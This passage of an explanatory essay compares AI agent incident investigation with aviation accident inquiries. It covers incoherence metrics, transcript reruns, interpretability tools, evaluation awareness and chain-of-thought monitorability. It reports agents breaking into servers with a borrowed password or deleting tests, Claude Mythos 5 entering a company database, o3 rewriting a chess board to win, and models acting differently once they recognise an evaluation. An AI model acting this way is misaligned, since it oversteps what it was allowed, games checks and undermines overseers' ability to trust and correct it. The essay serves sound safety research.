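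| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 55% |

The calculation uses the Brier score, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. Each run becomes a row of three numbers, with a 1 for what the agent did and 0 for the rest. Agent C's average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the target is (1, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Its variance, the average squared distance of its runs from that average, is 0.66. The two add up to a total error of 1.20, the same as for Agent B, because both agents fail six times in ten, though in different ways.

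The result depends on how the analyst groups the actions. If using the password and deleting the test both count as "getting round the problem", Agent C's record becomes four successes and six identical failures, and its incoherence drops to 40%. Counting each method separately makes an agent that will do anything to remove an obstacle look erratic, even when its actions consistently lead to the same outcome.

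Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related attitudes, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Their most robust finding is that errors become more incoherent the longer a model reasons or acts. This also held when they compared runs longer and shorter than the median for the same question or task. One possible reason, which has little to do with the models, is that a long argument may be able to support more of the wrong answers than a short one.

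The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the right point faster than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging answers from several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs and left bias unchanged.

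Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. A strange act late in a long run may be a one-off, so it is worth rerunning the task before investigators look for a purpose in the act. However, the experiments date from the summer of 2025, and most of the tasks were far shorter than the 10-to-34-hour runs in the Claude incidents.

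*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, argues that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the everyday sense. An extremely capable model could score as highly incoherent if its tiny errors were nearly all variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. It adds that bias caused by lack of ability is not evidence of a wrong goal. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and distinguished this from consistency within a single transcript. Consistency within a transcript is closer to what investigators looked for on the three flights when they asked whether a pilot's inputs served one goal.

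### Why a consistent error can still be a mistake

Agent A uses the colleague's password ten times out of ten. It may have a fixed goal of getting into the server, or it may be misled by a file in its workspace that wrongly lists the password as shared. Either would produce the same act every time. To separate them, an investigator can correct the file and rerun the agent. If the agent then reports the problem, it was mistaken. If it finds another way in, the file was not the whole reason.

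Anthropic's internal research model made an error of this kind. When Anthropic replayed the part where the model tried to work out whether it was on the real internet, the model reached the wrong answer 75% of the time. The evidence was at least partly clear, since a separate copy of the model judged 66% of it to come from a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic inserted a statement in the model's reasoning that the company was real, the model backed off every time. But an outsider who saw only the resulting attacks would find them consistent and might well suppose that the model wanted to attack real companies.

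Inconsistency across runs doesn't rule out intent either. An agent may have a stable aim but act on it only when it sees an opportunity, and random differences early in a run can determine whether one arises.

Successive decisions within a run may not be independent. The research model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 130 actions, since 1 − 0.945¹³ is 52%. But it might never stop if the same misreading carried over from one stretch to the next. Anthropic did not know which was closer to the truth.

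### Rerunning, counting and looking inside

BEA could run the Air France pilot's recorded inputs through a simulation, but it could not test how he would have acted if something had been different. With an AI agent, an investigator can restore the situation just before the act, change one thing, and rerun the same model, hundreds of times if necessary.

Reruns need a control, because editing a transcript can itself change what happens. In Anthropic's test of the research model, adding a sentence to its reasoning that the company was real raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 100%, and adding one that everything was simulated reduced it to zero. Adding a neutral sentence raised it to 14%. Some of the effect of any edit may come from the interruption, but the rise to 100% is far too large for that to be the main cause.

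In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool results, which may differ from what real systems would have returned. Reruns also measure how likely an act was under certain conditions, but they cannot recover the run that did the damage. An act that recurs in 5% of reruns may therefore have had a trigger that nobody reproduced.

Investigators can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of text and another that scores how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the first tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. The second tool linked the activity to words of doubt, such as "probably", slightly more often in sentences about a simulation than in comparable sentences (11.6%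 of positions against 8.2%).

These results are suggestive, but the text-producing tool can make things up. It sometimes described Mythos 5 as building a justification for continuing when the model was openly writing out an argument for continuing. The tool may have detected a hidden motive or just paraphrased the visible text. Anthropic trusted the chain of thought and follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

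### No settled picture of normal behaviour

BEA could compare the Air France crew with 13 other crews that had faced the same failure. Such comparisons are just beginning for AI agents. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

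A handful of cases per half billion runs is a misleading rate for this misbehavior by Claude, because most of those runs offered no comparable opportunity. The agent had no open internet connection or no unsolvable exercise. A useful rate would include only the runs in which an agent could have done the same thing. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but without the number of comparable runs, nobody can tell whether that is many or few. A baseline for AI agents also goes out of date much faster than one for airline pilots, because a new model may behave differently from the last.

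### Does the model know it is a test?

Unlike the pilots on the three flights, a model in a rerun is taking part in an experiment, and it may be able to detect that. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models in which a simple classifier used only the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time for every model, where chance is 50%. The information is therefore present inside the model, but this does not establish that the model uses it. Summerfield and colleagues make the same point about models that can label transcripts as tests, arguing that the ability to distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs does not give a program information about where its own computer is.

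Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and searching its chain of thought for the word "test" will miss those cases.

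*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Anthropic ran into a related difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Their conduct may have been reasonable in a simulation, or they may be too ready to assume that they are in one. To tell which, Anthropic would need a setting that the model mistakes for a real one, which becomes harder to build as models improve.

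### How far to trust the reasoning text

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

A model's stated reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Summerfield and colleagues, citing the same study and an earlier one, give a range of 20% to 30%. At either rate, someone reading the reasoning would usually miss the real influence.

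These experiments may understate how useful reasoning text is in an incident. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, whereas a break-in takes many steps that it has to work out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it for the task. Otherwise it could be "performative", continuing long after the model had settled on an answer. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and therefore thought monitoring it was likely to work.

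This suggests trusting some parts of the text more than others. An agent needs the passages in which it plans its next commands, so they are probably a fair guide to what it was trying to do. It has less need of the passages that explain why the plan is acceptable, so they may be a weaker guide to why it acted. Mythos 5's reasoning was informative about how it meant to publish the package, but misleading about whether it went ahead because it believed it was in a simulation.

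Reasoning can also contain only accurate statements and still omit the factor that mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses this as a problem of *monitorability*, which it distinguishes from faithfulness.

The best check on an agent's stated reasoning is to change the factor it gave as decisive, run the model again, and see whether its behaviour changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes this method. If an agent wrote that it used a password because a file listed it as shared, it should stop using the password when the file is edited to list it as not shared. Anthropic ran much the same test on Mythos 5 with edited transcripts, and the model's stated reason mostly failed it.

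### The objection that researchers read in too much

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think researchers are too quick to find intent in model behaviour. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with people's, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers were delighted, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

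Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that presupposes beliefs and desires. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such moves could also be bad play. Summerfield and colleagues still accept that o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, often hacked.

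They also suggest a control. An investigator can replace the menacing details in a log with dull ones, keep the conflict between instructions, and rerun the agent. For example, a model that has to finish its work and also allow a shutdown may waver, but so may a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If the agent behaves the same way in the dull version, the conflict is probably enough to explain what it did.

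The usual reply is that a pattern can matter for safety whatever is happening in the model's mind. Mythos 5's entry into a company's database was a security breach regardless of the model's mental state. A developer who learns that a reminder becomes much less effective after three turns can repeat it more often without deciding whether the model has desires. Experiments that look for any failure at all also need fewer controls than those that estimate how often failures happen, because a single real break-in disproves the claim that an agent never breaks in.

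This reply is right about the harm, but the question of intent remains. Clearer instructions should mostly correct a misunderstanding, while an agent with a stable aim may look for another route when the first is blocked. An investigator can describe that difference without a theory of consciousness by recording which changes stop the behaviour and which only redirect it. In that limited sense, "the agent was trying to get in" is a prediction about how the agent would behave if the run were repeated with such changes.

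Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's general character from one role. It is less reassuring about an agent, which can do real harm while playing a role because it has working passwords.

They also reject the suggestion that, because the stakes are so high, researchers should count almost anything as evidence of scheming. A precaution can require less evidence than a finding. A 5% chance that an agent would repeat a break-in may be enough reason to cut off its network access, but not to report that the agent meant to break in.

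Investigators can also make the opposite mistake. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, uses the term "mimicry trap" for accepting that a performance looks intelligent but dismissing it as imitation. His examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and current debates about language models. An investigator reading an action log could similarly dismiss a threatening passage of reasoning as an echo of science fiction. The passage may well be an echo, but it could still determine the agent's next command. The investigator can test this by deleting the passage and running the agent again.
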